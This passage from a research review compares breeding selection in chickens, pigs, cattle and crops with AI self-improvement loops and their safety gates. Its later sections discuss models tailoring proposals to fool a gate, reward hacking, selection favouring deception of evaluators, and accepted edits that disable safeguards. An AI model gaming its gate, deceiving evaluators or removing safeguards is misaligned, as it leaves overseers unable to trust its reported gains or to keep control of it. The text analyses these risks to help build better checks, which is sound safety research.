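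The same estimates give the expected increase from selection for weight. The table assumes that weight rises by 37 g a year, that all of this gain is genetic, and that prevalence and heritability are at their 2007–2010 levels.

| Line | Yearly reduction in deformities from the cull (points) | Yearly increase from selection for weight (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 |

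By this calculation, the cull alone would now reduce deformities effectively in line A but only about cancel the effect of growth in lines B and C. The cull would have had a stronger effect in the 1980s, when more birds had deformities. The continued improvement in lines B and C suggests that selection among families in the index, better management, or both also contributed.

The calculation also helps explain why crooked toes stopped declining. Only 0.6% of birds in lines A and C had them, so rejecting every affected bird lowered the rate among the parents by at most 0.6 percentage points. With a heritability below 0.02, the inherited improvement was about 0.01 percentage points per generation.

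Aviagen dealt with a similar problem with hock burn by making the test harder. The condition had become too rare for effective selection, so from April 2010 staff added fewer fresh wood shavings to the floor. The wetter litter made more birds develop hock burn, which let the company distinguish susceptible families from resistant ones. An AI developer whose safety test passes almost every edit could use harder cases to find differences between the edits.

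Better measurement also uncovered defects that the old test had missed. Recorded tibial dyschondroplasia rose in 2007 when Aviagen introduced a more accurate X-ray device, then fell quickly in all three lines. Some birds that passed before 2007 probably had lesions too.

#### How much of the improvement was genetic

Kapell and colleagues did not correct the 25-year trends for changes in feed, lighting or litter. For example, deformities peaked around 2003, when the company reduced the phosphorus in the feed and changed how it recorded defects. The trends are therefore weaker evidence about genes than the Minnesota comparison is.

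Other evidence supports a genetic improvement in leg health. Kapell and colleagues cite a 2007 comparison of three modern lines with unselected lines dating from 1972. The modern birds were heavier and generally had better legs, and mortality did not differ significantly. In a separate experiment, tibial dyschondroplasia affected 5% of birds in a line selected against it, 98% in a line selected for it and 30% in a control line.

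A second breeding company, Cobb-Vantress, found a similar pattern in estimated breeding values, which are designed to remove the effects of shared conditions. Siegel, Barger and Siewerdt (2019), two of whom worked for the company, report in *Limb Health in Broiler Breeding* on five leg problems in three lines over 11 to 14 years. Four of the problems declined and the fifth did not get worse.

*Managing health issues in broilers* (2026) reports that removing birds with leg defects helped reduce leg problems, but fast-growing broiler chickens still have gait scores that indicate impaired walking. Aviagen added gait to its breeding goal only in 2011, so for most of the 25 years it selected against particular defects rather than directly for walking ability. The effects of selection also take about four years to reach commercial flocks.

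Fast growth may not be the only cause of poor walking in broilers. *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens* reports that fast-growing lines generally walk worse than slower-growing ones, but warns that selection has also changed the fast-growing birds' breast muscle and body proportions. Rates of leg disease are also hard to compare across studies of commercial flocks, because the flocks differ in housing and slaughter weight.

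### Single variants that acted as shortcuts

Milk yield, growth and fertility depend on many genes, but sometimes a single variant raises a measured trait while causing large hidden harm. DNA tests make it easier to separate the variant's effects from those of management, because researchers can compare animals with and without the variant in the same herds.

In pigs, a change of one DNA letter in *RYR1*, a gene that controls calcium release in muscle, causes porcine stress syndrome. Pigs with two copies of the variant can overheat and die when transport or fighting stresses them, and their meat is often pale, soft and wet. Pigs with one copy usually survive this stress and tend to be leaner, so selection for leanness favoured them. Van Marle-Köster and Visser link the spread of the syndrome to selection for fast-growing, lean pigs with large muscles.

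Careful handling can prevent some of the deaths but leaves the variant in the herd. An early test exposed piglets to the anaesthetic halothane, which made susceptible animals go stiff. It detected most pigs with two copies of the variant but missed most carriers, which have one copy. When two carriers mate, on average a quarter of their piglets inherit two copies. A DNA test introduced in the early 1990s also identified carriers, which allowed breeders to remove the variant.

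Carriers had lost margin without showing any harm, because their one normal copy of the gene is usually enough to prevent a crisis.

Nordic Red cattle have a variant that does even more harm. Kadri and colleagues reported in 2014 that a deletion of about 660,000 DNA letters kills embryos that inherit it from both parents. Cows with one copy give more milk. Carriers made up 13% of Danish, 23% of Swedish and 32% of Finnish Red cattle.

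A farmer sees these embryo deaths only as failed inseminations, which have many other causes. If 32% of the bulls and cows used for breeding are carriers and they mate at random, about 10% of matings join two carriers. A quarter of the embryos from those matings inherit two copies of the variant, which is always lethal. About 2.6% of all embryos die this way, so the average pregnancy rate barely changes.

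Carriers would have to be about 31% more likely than other cattle to become parents for the variant's frequency to hold steady at the Finnish level under random mating. Selection for milk could provide some of that advantage. Heavy use of a few carrier bulls could also have raised the frequency by chance.

Artificial insemination can spread a harmful variant even if the variant brings no benefit, because one bull can father thousands of calves. Van Marle-Köster and Visser attribute the spread of several inherited defects in dairy cattle, including a spinal malformation and an immune disorder, to the overuse of superior bulls. Breeders chose the bulls for their other genes, and the bulls passed on the defects as well.

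Variants that produce similar gains can have different side effects. In beef cattle, inactivating the myostatin gene increases muscle but reduces fertility, makes calving harder and lowers calf survival. The callipyge variant in sheep also produces heavy muscling. It makes the meat less tender, but van Marle-Köster and Visser cite a study that found none of the problems seen in cattle.

### Crops that failed on an untested trait

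The Lenape potato, released in the United States in 1967, passed its tests for making potato chips, with a high solids content and a good, pale colour when fried. Its breeders had not adequately tested it for glycoalkaloids, bitter toxins that help potato plants resist pests. Researchers later found about 30 mg per 100 g of potato, above the usual safety guideline of 20 mg, and growers withdrew the variety in 1970.

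Light, damage and growing conditions can all raise glycoalkaloid levels in potatoes. But Lenape had much higher levels than other varieties grown at the same sites, so genes were a large part of the cause. Breeders later used Lenape as a parent of successful chip potatoes with acceptable glycoalkaloid levels, including Atlantic. They could keep its frying quality without its high toxicity by testing for both.

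Maize with Texas cytoplasm failed on a larger scale. Cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, contains mitochondria, which have their own genes. Plants with the Texas type produce no viable pollen. Seed companies valued this because workers otherwise had to remove the pollen-bearing tassels from the mother plants to make hybrid seed. The hybrids yielded well in trials and showed no serious weakness to the strain of leaf blight then common in the United States.

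By 1970, about 85% of US maize carried this cytoplasm. A different strain of the fungus, race T, then spread through the crop and destroyed about 15% of the national harvest. The same mitochondrial gene, *T-urf13*, makes the plants male-sterile and leaves them vulnerable to the toxin that race T produces, so every plant selected for its labour-saving sterility also carried the weakness.

Warm, wet weather helped the disease spread in 1970, but maize with normal cytoplasm suffered much less in the same conditions. More trials against the common strain would not have revealed the danger, because the two types of maize differed little until race T was present. Breeders in the Philippines had reported in the early 1960s that maize with Texas cytoplasm was unusually susceptible to leaf blight there. After the epidemic, US seed companies returned to normal cytoplasm and again had to pay for removing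 tassels.

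## Proofs about AI gates, and how AI proposals differ from offspring

Cattle and maize can't adapt to breeders' tests, but a model that edits its own harness may learn what its gate rewards. Several papers from 2026 prove results about AI gates without relying on genetics. Their apparent contradictions with breeding theory usually come from an assumption about what the proposals are like.

### A ceiling on accepting safe changes

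Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks how many safe changes a gate can accept while keeping the total risk of accepting an unsafe one bounded. The gate measures each change, then accepts an unsafe one with probability δ and a safe one with probability t. Scrivens assumes that unsafe changes can produce any measurement result that safe changes can.

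For each result, let L be how many times more often safe changes produce it than unsafe ones do. Then t equals the average, over unsafe changes, of L multiplied by the pass mark (1 or 0). Hölder's inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product, gives

t ≤ Cδ^β

Here β lies between 0 and 1, and C depends on how well the measurements separate safe changes from unsafe ones. If scores follow a normal distribution and safe changes average 1 SD higher, one valid bound is t ≤ 2.72 × δ^(2/3). Dividing δ by 1,000 then divides the ceiling on t by 100.

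Over an endless run, the total risk stays finite only if δ keeps falling. If δ is proportional to 1/n² for the nth proposal, the ceiling on t falls as 1/n^(4/3), which also has a finite sum, so the gate accepts only a limited number of good changes however long the loop runs. Scrivens proves this whenever δ falls as 1/n^p with p greater than 1. If δ falls more slowly, for example as 1/(n ln²n), the total risk is still finite, but the best possible gate may go on accepting improvements forever.

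The finite case matters more in practice. Suppose a developer expects a million proposals and sets a total risk budget of 1, meaning the values of δ may add up to at most 1. Spreading the risk evenly maximizes the number of safe changes accepted, so δ is one in a million for each proposal. The cut-off must then be 4.75 SD above the average unsafe change, which is 3.75 SD above the average safe one. Even if all million proposals were safe, only about 87 would score high enough to be accepted. With the same budget and 100 proposals, the gate could accept about 9.

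A conjunctive gate is subject to the same ceiling, because its thresholds together form a single accept-or-reject rule. Extra tests can still raise the ceiling by adding information. Suppose the developer has four tests, each separating safe from unsafe changes by 1 SD, with unrelated errors. The best gate is a threshold on the sum of the four scores, which is a selection index. The sum separates safe from unsafe changes by 2 SD, and the gate accepts about 2,950 in a million safe changes. Culling with four equally strict separate thresholds accepts about 1,460 at the same risk, again fewer than the index but far more than a single test.

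Longer tests can help even more if the overlap comes only from luck in the choice of test items. Using about 23 times as many items would increase the separation from 1 SD to 4.75 SD, and the gate could then accept half of all safe changes at the same risk. But adding items of the same kind won't expose an unsafe change that does well on all such items.

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens tested gates on three simulated robots. Safe and unsafe changes differed by only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations, so almost no safe changes could pass within the same risk budget. However, these gates evaluated small neural networks from their parameters. A gate that runs an agent on real tasks may separate safe from unsafe changes much better.

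On another simulated system, none of the 18 gates kept total risk bounded while allowing unlimited improvement. But any gate whose error rate settles above zero must fail that standard, because its total risk grows without limit. The standard also treats every unsafe acceptance as permanent, which is too strict for mistakes that a developer can detect and undo in time.

### Proving a change safe

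The ceiling does not apply to a gate that accepts a change only with a proof that the change is safe. Scrivens shows this with a simulated robot that steers around obstacles using a network with 240 parameters. In a fixed set of scenarios, the starting network keeps the robot at least 0.326 units from every obstacle. If the robot's path moves by at most 44.57 units per unit of change in the parameters, then no change smaller than 0.326/44.57 = 0.0073 can cause a collision in those scenarios. To prove such a change safe, the gate only has to measure its size.

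This gate accepted all 500 proposals without an error, but only after Scrivens made them about 30 times smaller. It accepted none at their original size. Scrivens also compares the classifier's 87 acceptances with about 500,000 for a verifier, which amounts to assuming that half of all safe changes are small enough to pass. Much of the verifier's advantage comes from restricting what the system may propose.

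The figure of 44.57 is an estimate from trial changes, with a safety factor added. The bounds Scrivens could prove for networks of this size allow changes of only about 0.002.

Small steps can add up to a large change if the developer measures the clearance again after each series of steps. Scrivens did this while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7.6-billion-parameter language model. Over 200 training steps, the parameters moved 234 times as far as a single check would have allowed, and the safety check found no violations. At this scale the guarantee depends on estimated constants. A stricter check with 50 prompts later caught 20 violations that the simpler one had missed.

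A verifier therefore protects only the property that its safety check measures. It also requires only that some clearance remain after each series of steps, so a long run can use up most of the original surplus. This happened in the invented loop with a fixed safety floor.

### Why no automatic gate can be perfect

Scrivens's ceiling comes from overlapping measurements. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a limit that would remain even if designers knew exactly what they wanted to measure. They treat each AI system as a computer program, and the gate as a program that always stops with an answer. No such gate can both accept every improvement and reject every other change for all possible programs.

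The proof supposes that such a gate exists and constructs a candidate program that it gets wrong. The candidate runs a copy of the gate on itself. If the gate would accept it, the candidate fails its task and scores 0, the same as the incumbent, so accepting it was wrong. If the gate would reject it, the candidate succeeds and scores 1, so rejecting it was wrong. Kleene's recursion theorem, from computability theory, guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way.

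Moser and colleagues extend the result to a gate that only has to find one improvement among the proposals, if any exist. The result holds even if the gate can read the code that generates the proposals. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help either, if it must be right at least two-thirds of the time on every candidate. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to write a program that defeats the gate, but such a program still exists.

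This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't estimate how often real gates are wrong about real proposals. Either guarantee is easy to provide alone. For example, a gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad change. A gate that requires a formal proof of improvement is more useful, but it would miss infinitely many real improvements.

Real gates handle a limited number of candidates and stop each test after a set time, so a gate can run every candidate and compare the results. The self-referring program no longer works, because it would have to run its copy of the gate, which takes longer than the time limit. Moser and colleagues prove that under these limits both guarantees hold for the score within the time limit.

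The proofs about AI gates do not hold for performance that the gate doesn't measure. Suppose an agent can solve all ten tasks in a test, but too slowly to count, so its timed score is 0. Each edit makes the agent fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After five edits, its timed score has risen from 0 to 5, but it can solve only five of the ten tasks, even with unlimited time. Every edit passed a gate that made no errors on the timed score, and none exploited the gate's code.

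In breeding terms, slow success is an unmeasured trait, and in this example every gain in speed reduces it. Moser and colleagues built the example to prove that such a decline is possible, so it doesn't show how common the decline is. As a remedy, they suggest occasionally retesting the agent with a longer time limit.

### A guarantee for average performance

A gate can offer a weaker but useful guarantee if its designers accept a small chance of error. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a gate with one threshold for improvement on tasks where the incumbent fails and another for change on tasks where it succeeds.

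Suppose the incumbent fails 40% of the time, and an edit raises the average score in those cases by 25 points. That adds 0.4 × 25 = 10 points overall. If the average score in the other 60% changes by at most 5 points, the edit can lose at most 3 points there, so it gains at least 7 overall. The gate must also allow for estimation errors. If the 10-point gain could be off by 3 points, the average change on successful tasks by 2 points, and the failure rate by 2 percentage points, the guaranteed gain shrinks to 10 − 3 − 0.62 × 7 ≈ 2.7 points.

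Under their sampling assumptions, Cai and colleagues bound the probability that an accepted edit gains less than the guaranteed amount. The guarantees add up over many rounds if the developer collects new reference data after each accepted edit and keeps the combined chance of error small. They apply to average performance on the users' mix of tasks, so they don't protect a quality that the task score leaves out.

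The rule also stops working as the agent improves. Suppose tasks are either passed or failed, the permitted change on successful tasks is 5 points, and the combined estimation error is also 5 points. Once the agent fails fewer than about 9.5% of tasks, the gate can't confirm further improvement, because the possible gain is too small to cover the possible loss. The threshold on successful tasks is stricter than necessary because it counts gains as well as losses. Cai and colleagues show that measuring the losses directly can let the gate confirm improvements at higher success rates.

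### When effort is limited

Economists have studied untested qualities for decades. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides effort between several tasks and an employer who can base pay only on imperfect measurements of the results. In the case they focus on, the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, so paying more for one task draws effort away from the others. A factory worker paid by the piece may neglect quality or the care of the machines, and a teacher paid by test scores may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking.

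In their model, a fixed wage can be the best contract even when some results are easy to measure. The model also supports giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An AI developer could do the same by assigning checking to a separate agent with its own computing budget. Weakening the performance gate is only partly like paying a fixed wage, because the loop still selects, but more slowly.

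Wang and Huang (2026) apply this model to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that an agent has a fixed effort budget, that the evaluation covers only some of the qualities that matter, and that optimization makes the agent respond to the evaluation. They prove that the agent then puts no more than the ideal amount of effort into each untested quality, and typically less.

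If an agent has 10 units of effort to divide between two equally valuable qualities, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, the ideal split is 5 and 5. If only one quality is tested, and the agent's behaviour depends half on the test and half on the designer's real goals, the tested quality has a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.5. The best split for those weights is proportional to their squares, so the agent spends 8 units on the tested quality and 2 on the other.

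A tested quality can get too much effort even if the test gives it less weight than it deserves. In this example, lowering the test's weight from 1 to 0.8 still leaves the tested quality with 7.6 units, well above the ideal 5, because the untested quality has even less weight. Wang and Huang's corollary that an underweighted tested quality gets too little effort is therefore too broad, but their main result does not depend on it.

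Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because pairs of tools can interact. If each tool and each pair adds one quality that matters, 5 tools give 15 qualities and 50 tools give 1,275. A developer who writes three tests per tool covers all the qualities with 5 tools but only 12% of them with 50. These counts give every interaction equal weight, though many may hardly matter.

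#### Does the fixed budget apply to AI changes?

Wang and Huang predict a shortfall in the untested quality, while breeding theory allows that quality to rise or fall. They measure the shortfall against the ideal split, so the untested quality can fall short without declining over time. If the budget in the example grows from 10 to 30 units, the untested quality gets 6 units instead of 2, which is still below the new ideal of 15.

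The formula for animals that divide their energy between production and defence explains the remaining difference. Wang and Huang's fixed budget corresponds to every animal having the same total energy, which always makes the covariance between production and defence negative. The covariance can be positive only when the totals differ.

Assuming a fixed total effort suits an agent that already uses every permitted step well, but it fits many harness edits poorly. The Self-Harness edit against repetition, for example, could free steps for both working and checking. A rule that blocks a dangerous command takes almost no effort to apply, so removing it would free almost none. Wang and Huang also hold fixed how much quality each unit of effort produces, but retraining the model can change that.

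They acknowledge that effort on a tested quality may also improve an untested one, but argue that this only reduces the shortfall and doesn't remove it. The fixed-budget model therefore gives good reason to expect losses in a mature system working at its limit, but it can't establish whether AI edits in general will lead to losses or gains.

### Self-designing AIs and deception

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* models whole lineages rather than one round of proposals. Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, but in this model each AI program designs its successors, and the possible designs form a tree that never returns to an earlier program. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that humans give to its descendants.

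Fitness need not rise in such a tree, because if every program designs only worse successors, selection has nothing better to choose from. Average fitness approaches the highest level that any program in the tree can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a copy that goes on copying itself unchanged. In an ordinary AI loop, keeping the incumbent until something scores better gives similar protection against worse successors.

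The result on deception also assumes that fitness is the sum of contributions from real capability and from deceiving the evaluators, and that the two are inherited independently. If capability can contribute at most 10 units and deception at most 2, average fitness approaches 12, which is possible only if both approach their maximum. Selection therefore favours deception even though capability can contribute five times as much.

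The outcome could be different if deception reduced the fitness a program gains from capability. If each unit of fitness gained from deception reduced capability's contribution by 2 units, the fittest programs would be honest. If the reduction were only half a unit, deception would still increase fitness. As in breeding, the direction of selection on deception depends on how the two traits are related, and the model assumes they are independent.

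The paper suggests judging programs by their performance on objective tasks instead of by human opinion. That would remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators, though programs could still find shortcuts in the tasks.

### Which breeding predictions survive

Breeding theory assumes that parents produce varied offspring without regard to the breeder's test. AI proposals break this assumption in several ways, and each affects different predictions.

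**A model can tailor its proposals to the test.** It may learn what passes from past decisions, a reviewer's comments or direct access to the gate. Suppose it puts the same scoring trick into every proposal. The trick has no covariance with passing, because accepted and rejected proposals all contain it. Every accepted version therefore has the trick, even though selection didn't spread it.

The covariance-with-passing identity still holds for AI proposals, but it gives only the difference between accepted proposals and the average proposal. A developer must also compare the average proposal with the incumbent. Moser and colleagues note that generating proposals without any information about the gate blocks their self-referring construction, but such isolation is hard to maintain in a loop that learns from its results. Unlike offspring in breeding, AI proposals can also be aimed at a useful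 goal, as when a developer asks a model to preserve a safeguard.

**There may be only one lineage.** A breeder averages over many parents, but a typical loop replaces one incumbent with one accepted edit. Suppose each accepted edit has an independent effect on an untested quality, with a mean of −0.1 units and an SD of 1 unit. The chance that the quality is higher than at the start is 31% after 25 edits and about 2% after 400. The predicted direction holds for the average of many loops or for a very long one, but a single short run can easily go the other way.

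A single lineage also has no recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes that gradually separates linked genes. A harmful change accepted along with a useful one therefore stays until another edit removes it. The Bulmer effect mostly disappears too, because each round's variation comes from new proposals rather than a varied set of selected parents.

Some developers keep several versions and merge their best parts, which reintroduces recombination. The tree model excludes merging, so its results may not apply to those systems.

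**Single edits can have large effects.** Most genes change a trait slightly, but one edit can switch off a safeguard completely. The identity still holds in this case, but forecasts that assume normal distributions may fail, and the main danger can be missed by looking only at the average. Suppose 1% of proposals disable a particular safeguard, and these edits pass three times as often as others because they save time. About 3% of accepted edits then disable it, and the chance that at least one of 50 accepted edits does so is 78%. If these edits passed only as often as others, the chance would still be about 40%. Checking for the safeguard directly would protect it better than any forecast of the average.

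**Covariances can shift with each accepted edit.** An edit may change which improvements the agent can propose next. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which, after a successful first update, the agent cannot generate another edit that meets the gate's requirements. Predictions for one round still hold if the developer uses current estimates, but forecasts over many rounds are less reliable than in breeding.

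The energy formula suggests one way the sign could reverse. Early in a loop, many edits may remove wasted steps, so proposals differ mainly in how much useful effort they make available, and performance and checking tend to improve together. Once most of the waste is gone, proposals differ mainly in how they divide that effort, and gains in performance start to reduce checking. So an audit that finds no harm in the first ten rounds would be weak evidence about the next hundred.

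## AI experiments on whether accepted gains are real

The breeder's equation predicts that part of any selected gain is luck. AI developers can check this more directly than breeders can, because they can rerun the same edited system on hundreds of new tasks. Experiments from 2026 support the equation for a single round of selection, but their results conflict on whether stricter acceptance rules lead to a better system.

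Luck matters because many loops select on very few test items. *SkillSmith* (2026), a loop that writes instructions and tools for AI agents, used 17 questions from one benchmark and 8 from another to choose between versions and check for losses. *GraphSkillEvo* (2026) used 18 questions on two of its five benchmarks. With 18 questions, one lucky answer raises the score by 5.6 percentage points.

### How much of a winner's lead is real

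Hu and Tang ran loops in which a Qwen language model rewrote its own instruction. In each round, the model received the current instruction, a description of the task and four failures, and wrote four new versions. The loop scored them on a selection set, a group of test items that stayed the same in every round. Under greedy acceptance, the best new version replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. The tasks, with their benchmarks, were sorting questions by the kind of answer they require (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77) and school maths (GSM8K).

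In some runs, Hu and Tang also scored every rewrite on 600 held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites did, depending on the model and task. On average, later rewrites lowered held-out accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

The best of four noisy scores tends to belong to a rewrite that had good luck, so it overstates that rewrite's quality. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. To predict its size, Hu and Tang calculate heritability within a single round. All four rewrites compete with the same incumbent on the same items. If the incumbent was unlucky on those items, all four look better by the same amount, which can't affect which of them wins. Only errors that differ between the rewrites matter:

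h_w² = s² / (s² + e_w²)

As before, s² is the variance of the true effects, but e_w² includes only the errors that differ between the rewrites. The winner's expected true lead over the average rewrite is its measured lead multiplied by h_w².

The table shows the average result when the highest-scoring of four rewrites is picked. It is calculated for true effects with an SD of 3 points and for errors that differ between rewrites with a variance of 0.06 per test item, which is realistic for these loops.

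| Selection items | Heritability within the round | Measured lead over the average rewrite (points) | True lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.19 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| 256 | 0.79 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

In the experiments with 16 items, the winner's true lead was 1 to 51% of its measured lead. Across set sizes from 8 to 256 items, the formula predicted this share with an average error of 6 percentage points. It predicted too high a share where a few rewrites were disastrous, because it assumes a bell curve. This check used true effects that Hu and Tang had measured in the same runs, so it tests the form of the formula more than its ability to forecast.

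A loop can also estimate h_w² from its own logs, without held-out items. These estimates had an average error of about 10 percentage points over many rounds and runs, but those from a single run with 16 items varied widely.

### Twenty rounds on the same items

Hu and Tang then wrote down their hypotheses before running eight new 20-round loops in each of four settings. The model's failure examples now came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table gives the results for greedy acceptance. Inflation is the final version's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy.

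| Model size and task | Real gain, 16 items (points) | Real gain, 256 items | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion parameters, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

Final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77 with 16 items, the loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

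The error builds up because each round selects on the same items. With 16 items, inflation averaged about 8 points in the first three rounds and 14 points in the second half of the run, after subtracting any starting difference.

A loop can overfit its selection set even if the editing model never sees that set. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, ran a prompt-editing loop on six kinds of puzzle. With 10 selection items per puzzle type, the loop overstated its gain by 6.8 points when the editing model saw failures from the selection set, and by 4.6 points when it saw only failures from other items. With 40 selection items per type, the loop overstated its gain by about 1 point in both cases.

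More elaborate optimizers have the same problem. Hu and Tang tested GEPA, which evolves a collection of prompts and returns the one with the best validation score. When GEPA started from a strong program and used 16 validation items, its validation scores implied a gain of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77. The real gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

A larger selection set makes scores more accurate but does not always produce a better system. GEPA's real gains did not grow with the size of the validation set, possibly because scoring each prompt on fewer examples let it try many more prompts within the same budget. However, *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) reports that enlarging the validation set improved an agent's success on simulated household tasks by 2.0 to 4.3 points. The agent already solved most of these tasks, so a small set contained too few failures to learn from.

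To report progress accurately, a developer can score the starting and current versions on items that the loop never uses for selection. Hu and Tang found that, in loops that selected on 16 items, scoring on 64 separate items removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This check used a tenth as many evaluations as the loop. But the remaining error was about as large as the average real gain, so a developer needs several hundred items to detect gains of a few points.

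### Stricter rules in the same loops

If greedy acceptance keeps lucky edits, a stricter rule should do better. Hu and Tang tried three.

The McNemar test uses only the items that exactly one of the two versions gets right, counting each as a win or a loss for the rewrite. It accepts the rewrite if coin flips would produce a lead this large less than 5% of the time. That requires at least five wins and no losses, or a larger lead if there are losses. With 16 selection items, this rule accepted only 3 rewrites in 32 runs, while greedy acceptance accepted 69. On TREC, selection with the test gained 7.4 points less than greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 points less with the larger one.

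The second rule chose the best rewrite on half the items and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half. The third used earlier runs to estimate each rewrite's true gain, and accepted the best one if that estimate was positive. With 16 items, these rules ended 1.6 and 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average. Both differences could be due to chance, but neither rule showed an overall benefit.

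Hu and Tang suggest that reusing the items may already make greedy acceptance stricter than it looks. Suppose the incumbent's true accuracy is 60%, but it was accepted with a lucky score of 70%. A rewrite that has a true accuracy of 65% and scores 65% will lose to it. The incumbent's luck is a hidden margin that later rewrites must overcome, unless they are similar enough to share that luck. The pattern of accepted gains fits this explanation, but the experiments don't isolate the cause. Drawing new items every round would remove the hidden margin, yet it did not raise the final gain in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it.

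### SAGE and the cost of breaking solved tasks

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) builds a loop in which one model edits a skill document, a written procedure that another model follows. The loop keeps an edit if it raises the total score on a validation set, so an edit that fixes eight tasks and breaks seven passes.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, kept SkillOpt's method of proposing edits but replaced its acceptance rule with a conjunctive gate. It has three conditions:

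- The number of tasks fixed must exceed the number broken, with each broken task counting at least as much as a fixed one.
- The fixes must outnumber the breaks by more than luck would easily explain.
- The edit may break only a limited share of the tasks that the incumbent already solves.

If a broken task counts double, an edit must fix more than two tasks for each one it breaks. The statistical test then checks whether the true share of fixes among all changed tasks is above two-thirds. If the true share were exactly two-thirds, an edit that changed eight tasks would fix all eight about 4% of the time, so that result would pass at the 5% level.

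Wang and colleagues compared the two gates on five benchmarks with four language models. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4. The share broken is the percentage of previously solved tasks that accepted edits broke.

| Benchmark | Share broken, greedy | Share broken, SAGE | Final score, greedy | Final score, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath (advanced maths) | 36.5% | 0% | 34.2 | 48.8 |
| OfficeQA (office documents) | 42.8% | 0% | 32.9 | 45.1 |
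| SpreadsheetBench | 16.6% | 0% | 47.6 | 51.2 |
| SearchQA (search questions) | 4.8% | 3.7% | 81.7 | 84.2 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 2.5% | 1.9% | 66.6 | 72.9 |

SAGE had a higher final score than greedy acceptance in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 8.7 points on average. Its share of broken tasks was lower in 19 combinations and the same in the other.

The gate directly limits the share of broken tasks, so the lower share is partly automatic. The final scores are better evidence, but fewer broken tasks can't fully explain them. SAGE still scored 8.4 points higher with the model GLM-5.2 on SearchQA, the one combination where both gates' accepted edits broke the same share of tasks. The statistical test may have filtered out lucky edits, or the gap may be chance variation between the two runs.

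### Why SAGE and the Qwen loops disagree

Hu and Tang's loops began with one-sentence instructions, and on TREC the early rewrites brought large real gains. A strict test on 16 items rejected many of these improvements and had little harm to prevent. Of the 69 rewrites that greedy acceptance let through with 16 items, 19 lowered held-out accuracy, only 13 of them by 1.8 points or more. On LiveMath and OfficeQA, however, greedy acceptance let through edits that broke more than a quarter of the solved tasks with every model.

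The experiments also use different acceptance rules. Wang and colleagues got 6.2 points of SAGE's 8.7-point advantage from the comparison of fixed and broken tasks, without the statistical test. Hu and Tang tested no rule that gives broken tasks extra weight. SkillOpt also gives its rejected edits to the model that writes the next ones, so a stricter gate may lead to better proposals. Hu and Tang give their model no record of which rewrites failed.

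Hu and Tang's result is more reliable because they used eight runs per setting, 600 held-out items and hypotheses fixed beforehand. Wang and colleagues don't report the sizes of their test sets, the number of repeated runs or error ranges. They also tuned SAGE's settings on held-out data, while the greedy rule has nothing to tune. Twenty wins out of 20 would be very unlikely if the gates were equally good, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

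A third experiment, *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), helps to show when strictness is useful. Its proposed test works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1 and considering only items that exactly one version gets right. The stake grows by half when the edited version is right and shrinks by half when the incumbent is right. The gate accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20. An edit that is no better than the incumbent has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, even if the developer checks after every item. To reach 20, an edit needs at least eight more wins than losses.

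ZayxShawn planted one harmful instruction in a prompt, so that removing it would bring a large, known gain. Greedy acceptance and the betting test both usually found this gain, but 30 to 42% of the edits that greedy acceptance kept brought no real improvement. The betting test kept only the edit that mattered. With a smaller planted gain of about 18 points, the betting test captured 14 points and greedy acceptance captured all 18.

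In runs with no large gain available, greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72 to 100% of them were false gains. The weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. Hu and Tang did not see such a decline in their pre-registered runs, so the decline may depend on the model and the proposals.

A strict test therefore does well when real gains are large or absent, and does worst when gains are real but too small for it to confirm. It also filters out edits that have no effect. *Masked Erosion* (2026) reports that such edits passed a greedy gate 40% of the time and a paired test about 1% of the time. A simplified version of the Self-Harness rule accepted 32% of them.

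### Forecasting a trait that the gate does not score

Another experiment used the breeder's equation to forecast how a model's values change when it trains on its own answers. Fine-tuning first gave small models a preference for risky gambles or a tendency to describe themselves as writing insecure code. In each round, each model wrote six answers to each prompt, a judge kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those.

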